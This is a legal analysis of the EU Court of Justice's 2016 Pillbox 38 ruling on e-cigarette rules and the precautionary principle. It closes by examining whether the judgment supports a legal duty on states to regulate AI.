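# The Pillbox 38 e-cigarette ruling as a precautionary precedent for regulating AI

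## What was the case about, and which rules of EU law decided it?

In *Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the validity of special EU rules for electronic cigarettes. An e-cigarette turns a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales, without burning tobacco. The EU's legislature, the European Parliament and the Council, adopted the rules in 2014, when scientists disagreed about how harmful e-cigarettes were and whether they led people towards smoking or away from it. A British manufacturer argued that products so much milder than tobacco should have no special rules. On 4 May 2016 the Court rejected its challenge on every ground, relying partly on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take protective measures before anyone has proved that a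 risk exists or how large it is.

Lawmakers who consider regulating artificial intelligence (AI) face a problem similar to the one in Pillbox 38: a new product, a fast-growing market and experts who disagree about the dangers. The judgment does not concern AI, and lawyers have seldom applied it to AI, so any argument from it about AI regulation is by analogy. The strength of that argument depends on exactly what the Court decided in 2016 and which legal tests it used, most of which are older than the e-cigarette trade.

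### The market and the national rules before 2014

In December 2012 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a new directive on tobacco products. A directive is an EU law that each Member State has to write into its own national law. The Commission's accompanying *Impact Assessment* (2012) studied the proposal's likely effects and the alternatives.

European Commission staff had no reliable trade statistics for e-cigarettes, so they relied on one supplier's estimate that the EU market was worth EUR 400 to 500 million, about a third of one per cent of the retail market for tobacco. A British trade association reported growth of 20 to 30 per cent a month. Most of the businesses were small distributors, though the big cigarette companies had begun to take an interest. Chinese factories made most of the devices, which then moved freely around Europe. Dutch vendors, for example,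 made only about a fifth of their sales at home and about three fifths to vendors in Germany.

Seven per cent of EU citizens had at least tried an e-cigarette. In an online survey of more than 3,500 users, 92 per cent were using them to quit smoking or cut down, although people who answer such surveys are probably keener on e-cigarettes than most users. A Polish survey found that one in five young people had tried e-cigarettes. A manufacturer could cite the online survey to present e-cigarettes as a way to quit smoking, while a health ministry worried that they lead people to start smoking could cite the Polish one.

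National governments regulated e-cigarettes very differently. Of the 27 Member States at the time, 14 told the Commission that they would treat at least some e-cigarettes as medicines. Lithuania and Greece banned them under their tobacco laws, Malta and Poland regulated them and prohibited advertising, and nine countries, including the UK, had no specific rules. Practice varied even among the 14, since Germany looked only at the nicotine liquid and France went by the nicotine level. A seller could therefore need a medicines licence in one country, break the law in another and face only general product-safety law in a third. To remove a product from the market under that general law, a regulator had to show that it was dangerous, which is hard to do with something so new.

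These differences gave the EU grounds to legislate. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the legislature to replace differing national rules with common ones (harmonisation) so that goods can move freely. The Commission had wanted to regulate products above a certain nicotine threshold under medicines law, but Parliament and the Council chose a separate regime in Article 20 of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40/EU).

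Article 20 requires manufacturers and importers to notify the national authorities before they sell a new product, but they need not wait for approval, as they would under an authorisation scheme. Sellers must also respect limits on nicotine strength and container size, meet quality and child-safety standards, enclose a leaflet, print a health warning and report each year on their sales and customers. The article bans most advertising and sponsorship with cross-border reach. Member States may ban distance sales from abroad, including internet sales, and they kept control of flavours, age limits and smoke-free places. The article does not cover products that already fall under medicines or medical-device law.

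### From the High Court to Luxembourg

Pillbox 38 (UK) Ltd makes and distributes e-cigarettes and refills under the Totally Wicked brand. In 2014 it asked the High Court in London for judicial review, the procedure in which English judges check whether a public authority is acting lawfully. The claim formally challenged the UK government's "intention and/or obligation" to implement the directive, but its real target was Article 20. When the company announced the claim, it complained that this article put e-cigarettes at an "unjustified competitive disadvantage to tobacco products" (Totally Wicked, 2014).

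An English judge could not settle that, because only the Court of Justice has jurisdiction to declare EU measures invalid. Mr Justice Turner noted that the parties agreed on this point in *Philip Morris Brands Sarl v The Secretary of State for Health* (2014), a parallel High Court claim by tobacco companies against the same directive. A national court with an arguable claim of this kind therefore pauses its case and refers the question to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling under Article 267 TFEU. The High Court did this for Pillbox after a hearing on 6 October 2014.

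The European Parliament, the Commission and the French government wanted the Court to refuse to answer the High Court's question. They argued that there was no genuine dispute, that Pillbox was using a British claim to get round the Treaty's system of remedies, and that the question was hypothetical. The Court disagreed, finding it enough that the company and the minister differed on whether the claim was well founded and that the High Court had accepted the claim as admissible.

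The High Court included very little analysis of its own when it referred the case. It reproduced some of Pillbox's arguments and called them "reasonably arguable". Jonathan Griffiths, who teaches intellectual property law at Queen Mary University of London, describes how Advocate General Kokott criticised it for doing the same in the tobacco companies' case. In December 2015, in public, non-binding opinions, she advised the Court to reject both British challenges and Poland's challenge to the ban on menthol cigarettes. The Court ruled in Pillbox 16 days before the deadline for Member States to put the directive into national law.

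### The grounds of challenge

The content of the reference mattered because the Court examines validity only on the grounds that the national court has set out. Pillbox had raised these:

- Proportionality requires an EU measure to suit its aim, go no further than necessary and not impose costs out of proportion to that aim. Pillbox argued that e-cigarettes were less harmful than tobacco, or even good for public health, and that no impact assessment had covered the rules the legislature finally chose.
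- Legal certainty requires rules clear enough for the people they bind to know what they have to do. The company objected, for example, to a duty to report nicotine doses under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions", since no two users inhale alike.
- Equal treatment requires the legislature to treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless it has an objective reason to do otherwise.
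- Free competition, as Pillbox used the term, meant that the law should not tilt the market towards tobacco. The Court found nothing in this that the equal-treatment argument did not already contain.
- Subsidiarity allows the EU, outside the areas that belong to it alone, to act only where Member States cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better. Several national parliaments had objected to the draft directive on this ground.
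- Articles 16 and 17 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protect the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property, including intellectual property. Pillbox claimed that the advertising ban infringed both.

The Charter claim depended largely on proportionality. Article 52(1) of the Charter allows the legislature to limit a right if it does so by law, leaves the essence of the right intact and respects proportionality. A company that can still make and sell its product will usually find it hard to show that the essence of its business freedom has gone, so the main question is whether the limit is proportionate, which was already the focus of Pillbox's challenge.

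### Proportionality and manifest-error review

The Court of Justice of the European Union stated the proportionality test in paragraph 48 of the judgment. A measure must pursue a legitimate objective and be appropriate for attaining it. It may not exceed what is necessary, so a legislature choosing among several appropriate measures must take the least onerous. Its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims.

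Member States may, for example, ban internet sales from abroad. A judge would ask whether such a ban helps to keep the products away from young people, then whether a milder measure, such as the age limits Pillbox proposed, would work equally well, and then whether the loss to sellers is out of proportion to the gain in health. Applied strictly, this test would be severe, because a well-advised company can describe in court a milder alternative to almost any regulation.

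The next paragraph of the judgment is much less strict. Where legislation involves political, economic and social choices and calls for complex assessments, the legislature has broad discretion, and the Court will strike down a measure only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. The Court took this light test, called manifest-error review, from *British American Tobacco*, its 2002 judgment on the previous tobacco directive. In the parallel tobacco case, as Griffiths reports, Kokott applied the word "manifestly" to every step, so that a measure falls if it is manifestly unsuited to its aim, goes manifestly further than necessary or brings manifestly disproportionate disadvantages.

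A challenger therefore has to show that the legislature's choice was plainly wrong. Showing that a milder rule might have worked about as well, or that respectable scientists read the evidence differently, is not enough. Disagreement among experts tends to help the legislature, because it makes any one choice harder to call plainly wrong. Griffiths adds that national legislation formally faces a stricter proportionality standard than EU legislation, so a government that copied Article 20 on its own initiative could not count on as much leniency.

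### The precautionary principle

The EU treaties mention precaution once, in what is now Article 191 TFEU on environmental policy, and do not define it. The courts extended it to health law. Donati (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle under European Union Law*, dates this change to two judgments of 5 May 1998 about BSE, or "mad cow disease". The Commission had banned exports of British beef in 1996, after advisers to the British government reported a possible link between BSE and a fatal human brain disease. The UK and the National Farmers' Union challenged the ban in separate cases. The Court upheld the ban, ruling that where the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the institutions may act before the risk is fully known. According to Donati, parties now invoke the principle most often in public health.

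The Commission set out its own understanding of precaution in a policy paper, the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), after the Council had asked for clear guidelines. The paper could not alter the Treaty, but it described how precaution should come into play. An authority identifies a potentially dangerous effect, scientists evaluate it as completely as they can, and precaution becomes relevant if the risk remains uncertain. The Commission placed precaution in risk management, the stage when officials decide what to do, and distinguished it from the caution that scientists apply to their own data. It considered how much risk a society should accept to be an "eminently political" question, and said the right response might be a binding law, a research project, a recommendation or no action at all.

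The Commission still wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with measures in similar fields. Authorities were to compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, and to review their measures as the science developed. The Commission also accepted that an authority might sometimes make the producer supply the missing evidence, though not as a general rule, and it warned against using precaution to disguise protectionism.

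The Court took its wording in Pillbox from *Neptune Distribution*, which it had decided less than five months earlier. The French authorities had ordered a seller of sparkling mineral water to stop suggesting that its brands were low in sodium. The Court's press release, *The sodium content of natural mineral waters must be calculated* (2015), explains that a producer must count the sodium in bicarbonate as well as in table salt before it may make such a claim. According to Judging the Charter, an online collection of case summaries, precaution was relevant because nobody could rule out a health risk from high intake of sodium in its various chemical forms.

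The formula that the Court carried over from this case has two parts. The first, from the BSE judgments, allows authorities to protect human health before the reality and seriousness of a risk are "fully apparent". Under the second, precaution justifies restrictive measures if studies have failed to determine the existence or extent of the risk, because their results are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise, and real harm to public health remains likely "should the risk materialise". The Court set no numerical threshold for the probability of the danger itself, although, as Donati points out, its case law excludes purely hypothetical risks with no scientific basis.

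In Pillbox, the Court set out the precautionary principle and then examined proportionality and legal certainty in light of it, although precaution was not itself a ground of challenge. A lack of proof of harm therefore did not by itself count against the legislature.

### What the ruling settled, and for whom

The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that nothing it had examined cast doubt on the validity of Article 20. This standard answer is narrower than a declaration that the article is valid, because it covers only the grounds that the High Court referred. Another national court could still refer Article 20 to the Court on a ground that Pillbox had not raised.

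The ruling bound the High Court, which had to finish Pillbox's case treating Article 20 as valid. Courts elsewhere in the EU could not declare the article invalid, either before or after the ruling. A finding of invalidity would have had a wider effect, because since *International Chemical Corporation* (1981) any national court may treat an EU act as void once the Court of Justice has declared it invalid, even in a case between other parties.

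In practice the Court builds on its earlier judgments and calls the result its "settled case-law", though those judgments do not strictly bind it in the way that higher English courts' decisions bind lower ones. A chamber of five judges decided Pillbox, rather than the Grand Chamber of fifteen that takes the most important cases, so the Court probably thought it was applying existing law. It quoted a sentence about mineral water to decide a dispute about nicotine, and a later court could quote the general tests in Pillbox in the same way to decide a dispute about software. That court could not reuse the findings about e-cigarettes, because they depend on the evidence the parties submitted about that one product.

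## How did the Court get from uncertain science to a valid law?

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the equal-treatment claim first, although the parties had argued mostly about proportionality. Pillbox complained that the law treated e-cigarettes worse than tobacco, which does more harm. The Court answered that the two products are not in comparable situations. E-cigarettes contain no tobacco, they vaporise a liquid instead of burning anything, and they were "relatively new products, whose risks to human health still need to be clarified".

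Advocate General Kokott had put most weight on the novelty of e-cigarettes. Her Opinion, printed after the judgment in IPPT's web edition of the case, *Pillbox v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), contrasted tobacco, whose risks scientists have studied at length, with e-cigarettes, which were still unfamiliar to much of the public, "at least at present". Pillbox had also compared e-cigarettes to coffee and alcohol, which she found even less similar. The qualification "at least at present" matters because part of the case for separate rules will lapse as e-cigarettes lose their novelty, even though their composition will still differ from tobacco's.

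The finding on novelty also helped defeat later arguments. Pillbox objected that some of its duties were stricter than those on tobacco companies, and the Court replied that a comparison with tobacco was "irrelevant" because the products differ. Yet the Court had just compared the two regimes itself, remarking that the one for e-cigarettes was less strict. Kokott made the comparison openly. She found the e-cigarette regime lighter overall, with milder warnings and no EU ban on flavours, but admitted that a few duties were heavier, such as the leaflet in every packet. The company can check her answer duty by duty. Under the Court's approach, the maker of a new product gains almost nothing by showing that the law is easier on an older and more dangerous one.

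### The evidence on risk

Both sides submitted many studies. Pillbox presented e-cigarettes as largely harmless and useful for giving up smoking. The EU institutions and the governments supporting them warned of nicotine poisoning and addiction. They also feared that e-cigarettes would draw non-smokers towards tobacco (the "gateway" effect), that smoking would become socially acceptable again, and that smokers would use both products.

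The Court relied on a World Health Organization (WHO) report of 1 September 2014, *Electronic nicotine delivery systems*, without deciding which side was right. In it, the WHO identified risks from inhaling nicotine and toxic substances in the vapour, and from other contact with nicotine, particularly for children, adolescents and pregnant women. The WHO found the evidence on quitting too limited for any conclusion and could neither confirm nor reject the gateway effect. Pillbox itself conceded that the liquid and vapour contain toxic and carcinogenic components, though less of them than tobacco, and that scientists needed to do more research.

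That concession made the rest fairly easy, because nobody was arguing that the risk was imaginary and nobody could say how large it was. The precautionary principle is meant for that situation, and the Court held that the legislature "had to take account of" it. Kokott thought the health risks "very plausible" but considered it immaterial whether anyone could prove them. She added that precautionary measures must be non-discriminatory and objective, a condition the Court left out of its own statement of the principle. The omission probably changed nothing in this case, because the Court had already rejected the discrimination claim.

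The legislature cannot have relied on two of the documents the Court cited, because both came after the directive. Parliament and the Council adopted the directive on 3 April 2014, five months before the WHO report. The other document was a decision by the parties to the WHO's tobacco control treaty, who met in Moscow in October 2014 and invited governments to consider prohibiting or regulating e-cigarettes. The legislature had already mentioned the toxicity of nicotine, the danger to children and the possible gateway effect in the directive's preamble, so the later documents support concerns it held at the time. They are weaker evidence that it had studied those concerns properly before it acted.

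### Why have special rules at all?

Pillbox's broadest argument was that such a mild product needed no rules of its own. The Court replied that the market was growing and that national laws differed. It also cited the Moscow decision and the risks described in the WHO report, and concluded that the legislature had not manifestly exceeded its discretion.

The differences between national laws explain why the EU needed common rules, but those rules could have been very permissive. Precaution explains why the legislature could make them restrictive before the science was settled. The Court also relied on the national differences to reject the subsidiarity claim. Kokott noted that hardly any of the national parliaments that objected to the draft had said anything of substance about e-cigarettes.

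The Court accepted Pillbox's argument that no impact assessment had covered the final rules. But under the 2010 judgment in *Afton Chemical*, an impact assessment does not bind Parliament or the Council. Adopting a different measure from the one assessed, even a more onerous one, therefore did not by itself show that the legislature had manifestly gone too far.

The Court then listed what the institutions had done to inform themselves. A parliamentary committee held an open meeting with the industry on 19 March 2013 and a workshop with WHO experts, national authorities, scientists and consumer groups on 7 May. The Commission met two e-cigarette trade associations on 25 November. Kokott argued that the Commission's evidence was still a useful basis because its original plan had been stricter. She also argued that the legislative procedure would become "largely meaningless" if Parliament and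 the Council could adopt only what the Commission had assessed.

She is surely right about the role of an elected parliament, but a hearing is a poor substitute for an estimate of what each option would cost and who would pay. The Court had no such estimate from the Commission for the rules it was reviewing. Its answer protects the legislature's freedom to change a proposal but leaves the complaint about missing analysis largely unanswered.

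### Six months' notice

Article 20(2) requires manufacturers and importers to submit a notification six months before they put a product on the market, and again after each substantial modification. The notification must list the ingredients and emissions, provide data on toxicology and nicotine doses, describe the production process, and include a declaration that the company takes full responsibility for quality and safety. Products already on sale on 20 May 2016 could stay on the market, and companies had six months from that date to submit notifications for them.

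Pillbox called this an authorisation regime. The Court said the company had misread the text, since a seller does not need approval. At the hearing Pillbox argued that the six-month wait amounted to authorisation in practice. Kokott disagreed because the product may go on sale after six months unless the authority has intervened, so the authority cannot block it by doing nothing. She compared the wait to one that EU law already imposed on certain cosmetics.

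The Court relied on precaution, together with the Moscow decision's call to monitor e-cigarettes, to find notification a suitable measure. It also rejected Pillbox's proposal to set common product standards and drop the notification duty, reasoning that the legislature lacked the substantial data about the product that it would have needed to write standards. Kokott added that only notification could gradually produce those data.

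This reasoning is slightly at odds with Article 20(3), in which the same legislature set numerical standards. The most likely explanation is that lawmakers can cap a known poison without understanding the rest of the product, but they would need to know much more to write a full set of standards that could replace notification.

The Court rejected the company's claim that a six-month delay would hold back innovation, citing a lack of evidence. It added that similar or stricter schemes had not prevented innovation in medicines and medical devices. That shows innovation can continue under such schemes, but not how much of it they delay. Kokott suggested that notification might even encourage innovation by giving firms a reason to test their products properly.

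The Court also rejected Pillbox's objections to vague wording. It read the duty to report nicotine doses as a duty to give the minimum, average and maximum levels normally expected. It read the rule that devices must deliver nicotine consistently to mean that each puff should release the same amount under identical conditions. In the absence of an EU method, Member States or manufacturers could choose a reliable one. A legislature may set a general framework and leave the technical details for later.

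### The nicotine limit

Article 20 limits the liquid to 20 milligrams of nicotine per millilitre. It also limits refill containers to 10 ml and tanks and cartridges to 2 ml, so a full refill container holds at most 200 mg of nicotine and a full tank at most 40 mg. The Court accepted the volume limits easily, but Pillbox had a serious argument against the limit on strength.

The legislature had justified the 20 mg/ml limit in the preamble by saying that an e-cigarette at this concentration delivers about as much nicotine as a standard cigarette is allowed to, in the time it takes to smoke one. Pillbox replied that this compared two different quantities. The figure for a cigarette describes nicotine that reaches the smoker's bloodstream, while 20 mg/ml describes nicotine in the liquid, which does not show how much the body absorbs. If the body absorbs less from the vapour than lawmakers assumed,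 an e-cigarette at the legal limit is weaker than the cigarette it is meant to replace. Heavy smokers would then have less reason to switch, and a rule meant to protect health would cause some harm. Parliament, the Council and the Commission cited other studies to counter this argument.

The Court of Justice of the European Union never ruled on whether the comparison with a cigarette was sound. In paragraph 90 of the English judgment, it wrote that "It is necessary to rule on that question", but a "not" is very probably missing. In the rest of the sentence, the Court explains that the legislature had also relied on other objective evidence, which is a reason not to rule on the question, and it does not do so in the following paragraphs.

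Kokott accepted the comparison. She wrote that nothing in the proceedings had even begun to cast doubt on the legislature's assessment. That claim seems too strong. According to a footnote in the IPPT text of her Opinion, Pillbox had cited scientific evidence that the body metabolises nicotine from the two products differently, and the Council had disputed it with its own evidence.

The Court upheld the limit on four other pieces of evidence:

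- The WHO had noted a risk of overdose or poisoning. This justifies having a limit, though it does not favour 20 over any nearby number.
- A large majority of e-cigarettes on the EU market contained less than 30 mg/ml, and Pillbox did not contradict this. The figure does not help much, because many of those products could have been between 20 and 30. Kokott had a better one: the majority of popular products contained no more than 18 mg/ml.
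- Pillbox had written an open letter to the European Parliament on 8 July 2013, in which it acknowledged that someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day needs 18 to 24 mg/ml for an e-cigarette to be a credible replacement. The legal limit falls inside that range.
- Stronger liquids were not banned outright. A company could still sell them under the EU rules for medicines or medical devices, and the Court saw in this a provision for smokers who need a higher dose in order to quit.

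Pillbox's own letter is the most striking item, and it made it hard for the company to call the 20 mg/ml limit absurd. But the company's range also extends above the limit, so by its own estimate some ordinary smokers would need more than the law allows. Their remaining option was a product that had gone through a much more demanding procedure. Kokott thought the legislature should decide where consumer goods end and medical products begin.

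The evidence shows that 20 mg/ml was a defensible limit but not that it was the best one, and manifest-error review required no more than that. The Court found that the legislature had weighed several factors and had not acted arbitrarily, so it upheld the limit without endorsing the reason given in the preamble.

The Court did not mention the precautionary principle in its discussion of the nicotine limit. Nobody doubted that nicotine is toxic. The dispute was about where to set the limit, which fell within the legislature's broad discretion. A lawmaker defending a particular number would find this part of the ruling more useful than its general statements about precaution.

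### Advertising, distance sales and sales figures

The Court returned to precaution when it discussed the advertising ban. The ban covers promotion in print, online, on radio and on television, with exceptions such as trade publications. The Court found the ban suitable because it replaced differing national rules and meant that people, especially the young, would see fewer inducements to buy a product with possible health risks.

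The judgment is very brief on whether the ban was necessary. The Court cited the Moscow decision, in which the treaty's parties urged governments to consider "banning or restricting" advertising, and concluded that the legislature had not manifestly gone too far. It did not ask whether a milder restriction would have been enough, such as one that allowed advertisements addressed to adult smokers. Kokott observed, however, that nobody had suggested a milder measure that would work equally well.

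She also did some weighing that does not appear in the judgment. Member States could still permit posters and local advertising in shops, so the loss to companies was not total. A looser rule for e-cigarettes might have helped firms get round the ban on tobacco advertising. She concluded that the expected health benefit outweighed the commercial loss.

Pillbox thought it unfair that tobacco companies had built their brands through decades of advertising that newcomers could not match. Kokott replied that nobody could compel the legislature to "repeat the errors of the past". The Court agreed and went further, saying in paragraph 116 that precaution required the legislature to act, though lawyers can read that statement in more than one way.

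If a Member State chooses not to ban cross-border distance sales, common conditions apply to those sales. Pillbox proposed age limits instead, but the Court said nobody had established that these would protect young people effectively, since buyers can easily evade them when ordering from abroad. Kokott gave fuller reasons. Friends and relatives can pass products on, people often start using nicotine between 18 and 25, and an age limit does not stop foreign sellers from shipping products that break the directive's technical rules. She invoked precaution on this point. The Court did not, but it approved of how national choice lets governments adapt to new science and market changes.

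E-cigarette firms must report every year on sales volumes by brand and type, the preferences of consumer groups such as young people and non-smokers, how products reach customers, and summaries of any market surveys. Pillbox 38 wanted the authorities to commission surveys themselves. The Court answered that surveys give only part of the picture, and that firms probably collect most of these data anyway for commercial purposes. Tobacco companies had no similar duty, but the authorities already knew the tobacco market well. The Court thought a new product with uncertain risks "could, and indeed should" face closer monitoring.

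### Why the Charter claims failed

The Court agreed with Pillbox that the advertising ban interfered with the freedom to conduct a business, because it stopped companies from promoting their products. But the ban was set out in legislation and left the essence of the freedom intact, since Pillbox could still make and sell e-cigarettes. To assess whether the interference was proportionate, the Court referred back to its earlier paragraphs on the ban.

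The Court also rejected the property claim. Pillbox kept the essence of its right because it could still put its brand name on its products, and the Court relied on the same earlier paragraphs to justify the restriction. Kokott reached the same result with slightly different reasoning. She wrote that the right to property does not protect a company's hopes of future earnings, so the ban interfered with property only by limiting how Pillbox could use its trade mark, and that limit was justified.

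The Charter therefore added no stricter test. Kokott recalled that the legislature's discretion may be narrower where fundamental rights are at stake, depending on the right and on how serious the interference is, as the Court had said in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). But she found that the freedom to conduct a business can be subject to a broad range of public intervention, so she returned to the light test. A challenger who relied on a right that the Court guards more closely would have a better chance of persuading it to apply a stricter test.

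### How much was left of the necessity test?

The Court considered the milder alternatives the company proposed and gave a reason for rejecting each one. Some of the reasons are good. For instance, a leaflet has room for warnings that would not be legible on a small packet, and the user can keep it after throwing the packet away.

The company still had to name an alternative and show that it would protect health equally well, even though conclusive evidence on the product did not yet exist. The lack of data counted against common standards and the lack of proof counted against age limits, but neither counted against the legislature, because precaution allowed it to act without proof. Kokott said it made no difference whether the chosen measure was the only conceivable one, or even the most appropriate.

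The Court's answer to this criticism is the broad discretion it allows the legislature on political choices. That position is respectable, and a stricter court could have upheld much of Article 20 anyway, because most of it was mild. Kokott called the rules "relatively moderate" by international standards, noting that 13 of the 59 countries then regulating e-cigarettes had banned the sale of nicotine e-cigarettes. Stricter review could most easily have changed the outcome for the advertising ban, which was the heaviest restriction and the one whose necessity the Court examined least.

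## Does the ruling oblige lawmakers to act on an uncertain risk, or only allow it?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) used both permissive and mandatory language. In paragraph 55 it wrote that authorities facing an uncertain health risk "may" take protective measures, and that precaution "justifies" restrictions. In paragraph 60 it found that the risks noted by the WHO "required" the legislature to act consistently with precaution. In paragraph 116 it went further, writing that the legislature "was required to act in accordance with the precautionary principle". The mandatory language matters to anyone who wants to force a reluctant government to regulate a new technology, since a government that already wants to regulate needs only permission.

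"Required to act in accordance with" the precautionary principle could mean that the legislature must adopt some protective measure when there are serious warnings about a new product. It could also mean that the legislature must take precaution into account when it decides what to do, but may still do very little. The second reading fits paragraph 55 better, because the Court defined the principle there as a permission, and a legislature doesn't breach a permission by not using it. But in paragraph 116 the Court said the duty began "as soon as" the legislature learned of serious scientific information, which would be an odd phrase if lawmakers only had to consider the principle.

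### What paragraph 116 was answering

In paragraph 116, after upholding the advertising ban, the Court answered Pillbox's complaint that tobacco had a long head start in advertising. It said that tobacco's history could not oblige the legislature to allow the same campaigns for e-cigarettes and that, "on the contrary", the legislature had to act on the warnings.

The Court was therefore explaining why the legislature had no duty to be lenient. Nobody in the case argued that the rules were too weak, so the judges did not have to decide what would have followed if Parliament and the Council had ignored the warnings. They could not have ordered a remedy anyway, because in a reference about validity the Court reviews an existing law and cannot order the legislature to pass a new one.

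The Court based the duty on the second sentence of Article 35 of the Charter and on Articles 9, 114(3) and 168(1) TFEU. These provisions commit the EU to a high level of health protection across its policies. Article 114(3) applies this to harmonisation and adds that the institutions should take account of new scientific developments. None of the four mentions precaution. The underlying duty is to protect health to a high level, and precaution is a way to do so while the science is unsettled. A legislature that left a known poison within reach of children would find it hard to claim that it had met this duty. But the articles don't specify whether lawmakers should choose a ban, a warning label or a reporting scheme.

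### Has the Court enforced such a duty?

Paulini (2020) points out in *Fact or Fiction?* that most definitions of precaution in EU law give authorities discretion, but she also cites two from the EU's lower court that can oblige them to act. In *Pfizer* (2002), the court said precaution can require a public authority to act before harm appears. In *France v Commission* (2011), it said an institution must adopt provisional measures if a risk exceeds the level society considers acceptable. The second statement is less strict than it sounds, because someone must first make a political decision about how much risk is acceptable.

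Paulini mainly discusses *Blaise* (2019), in which the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice considered whether a law was too weak. Activists had damaged weedkillers containing glyphosate in a French shop, and in their defence they argued that the EU's pesticide regulation did not respect the precautionary principle. The Court accepted that the legislature must comply with the principle "when it adopts rules" on placing pesticides on the market. Those words support the milder reading of paragraph 116, because they apply to how the legislature regulates and leave open whether it must regulate at all.

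The Court did give the obligation some content by requiring the legislature to create a framework that gives the authorities enough information to assess the health risks. But it reviewed the regulation only for manifest error, and upheld it. Paulini complains that the judges did not really apply their own standard. For example, they asked whether the criteria for defining an "active substance" were clearly insufficient, when they should have asked whether the criteria gave regulators what they needed.

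Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, finds mixed results when litigants use the precautionary principle to challenge EU laws as too lax. She thinks the Court may find a breach if it has solid legal grounds, but prefers to leave the design of a regulatory system to the legislature. The EU legislature therefore has a duty to consider serious health warnings and aim for a high level of protection. The courts are unlikely to overturn its choice of measure, and they might also accept a decision to wait for better evidence.

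### From EU health law to every state

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden use the stronger reading of paragraph 116 to support the much larger claim that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree about whether this threat exists. They present precaution as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technologies. They then turn to human rights law, which requires states to protect life, because its courts and committees can hear complaints.

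The paper cites Pillbox on whether precaution requires action or merely justifies it. It cites paragraph 116 of the ruling for the proposition that "the state must act" as soon as it learns of serious scientific information about a new product's potential risks. It also cites the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not be used" as a reason for postponing measures against serious environmental damage, and a 2011 advisory opinion in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to states' general duty of due diligence.

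But the Court wrote "the EU legislature", and the substitution matters because the duty in paragraph 116 comes from the EU's Treaties and Charter. These do not bind the United States or China, where most of the companies building the most powerful AI systems are based. An international lawyer can still cite Pillbox as evidence that one legal system recognises such a duty. But Druzin and colleagues need agreement across many systems to show a general principle of international law, and their own footnotes record disagreement. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar, argued in 2007 that in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment.

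Their argument from the right to life is stronger and does not depend on Pillbox. In a 2019 commentary, the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), the Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to regulate dangerous activities such as waste sites and reservoirs near people's homes.

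The argument that states have a duty to act also has gaps. The Committee explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental threats. The European Court, in a case about police protection for individuals, required a "real and immediate" risk to life. States also keep some freedom to choose how they protect life, and the authors leave open what AI regulation should contain. Even if their argument succeeds, a government might satisfy the duty with fairly modest rules.

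John McGinnis, a critic of precautionary AI regulation, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing Cass Sunstein, who is one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle but accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good reply to McGinnis on policy, but it does not show that the law compels any state to follow Sunstein's advice.

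### Proof of safety, or permission to restrict?

The paper goes further and suggests that AI developers should have to prove their products safe, because they are best placed to know the dangers. It says no authority should allow an AI product onto the market until its potential adverse effects are "fully understood", including any threat to human existence. The paper concedes that this version of precaution lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay.

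Pillbox offers little support for this proposal. The notification scheme did not require companies to prove that their products were safe, and the Court stressed that it was "significantly less onerous" than an authorisation regime.

*Blaise* is the better EU authority for them. Under the pesticide regulation, the applicant must show that a product has no harmful effect on health, and the Court said this rule helps satisfy the precautionary principle. But the legislature had chosen the rule, and the Court did not say that the principle demands it for every risky product. Pesticide makers also have criteria to meet and recognised tests to run. Nobody has defined what it would take to understand an advanced AI system fully, so a rule requiring full understanding could amount to an indefinite ban.

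Druzin and colleagues also offer a weaker interpretation, in which precaution "does not require but rather justifies" restrictions. A state could then cite precaution in its defence if a trading partner or foreign investor challenged its AI rules. They point to WTO disputes over asbestos and hormone-treated meat, in which the Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. Pillbox directly supports this interpretation, at least within the EU, because paragraph 55 concerns this kind of permission. The ruling would not help anyone trying to force a government to act when it prefers to do nothing.

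### How much evidence does precaution need?

Even the permission to act early depends on some evidence. Pillbox had conceded that its products contained toxic substances, so the CJEU did not need to say how much evidence is enough. It said more in *B S and C A* (2020), usually known as *Kanavape* after the product, an e-cigarette containing cannabidiol (CBD) from hemp. A Czech producer had lawfully extracted the CBD from the whole plant, but France allowed trade only in the fibre and seeds. A court in Marseille gave two former directors of the French company behind Kanavape suspended prison sentences. The appeal court then asked the CJEU whether the French ban was compatible with the free movement of goods.

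The Court of Justice held that an authority relying on precaution must identify the possible harm to health, then assess the risk comprehensively using the most reliable data and the latest international research. The authority need not wait for full proof, but it may not rely on "purely hypothetical considerations". It may ban sales outright only if the risk appears "sufficiently established" on the latest science available at the time. This time the Court also required precautionary measures to be non-discriminatory and objective.

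The evidence before the Court suggested that CBD had no psychotropic or harmful effect, and the French ban apparently did not cover synthetic CBD with the same properties. The Court left the final assessment to the French judges but gave them good reasons to find against the ban.

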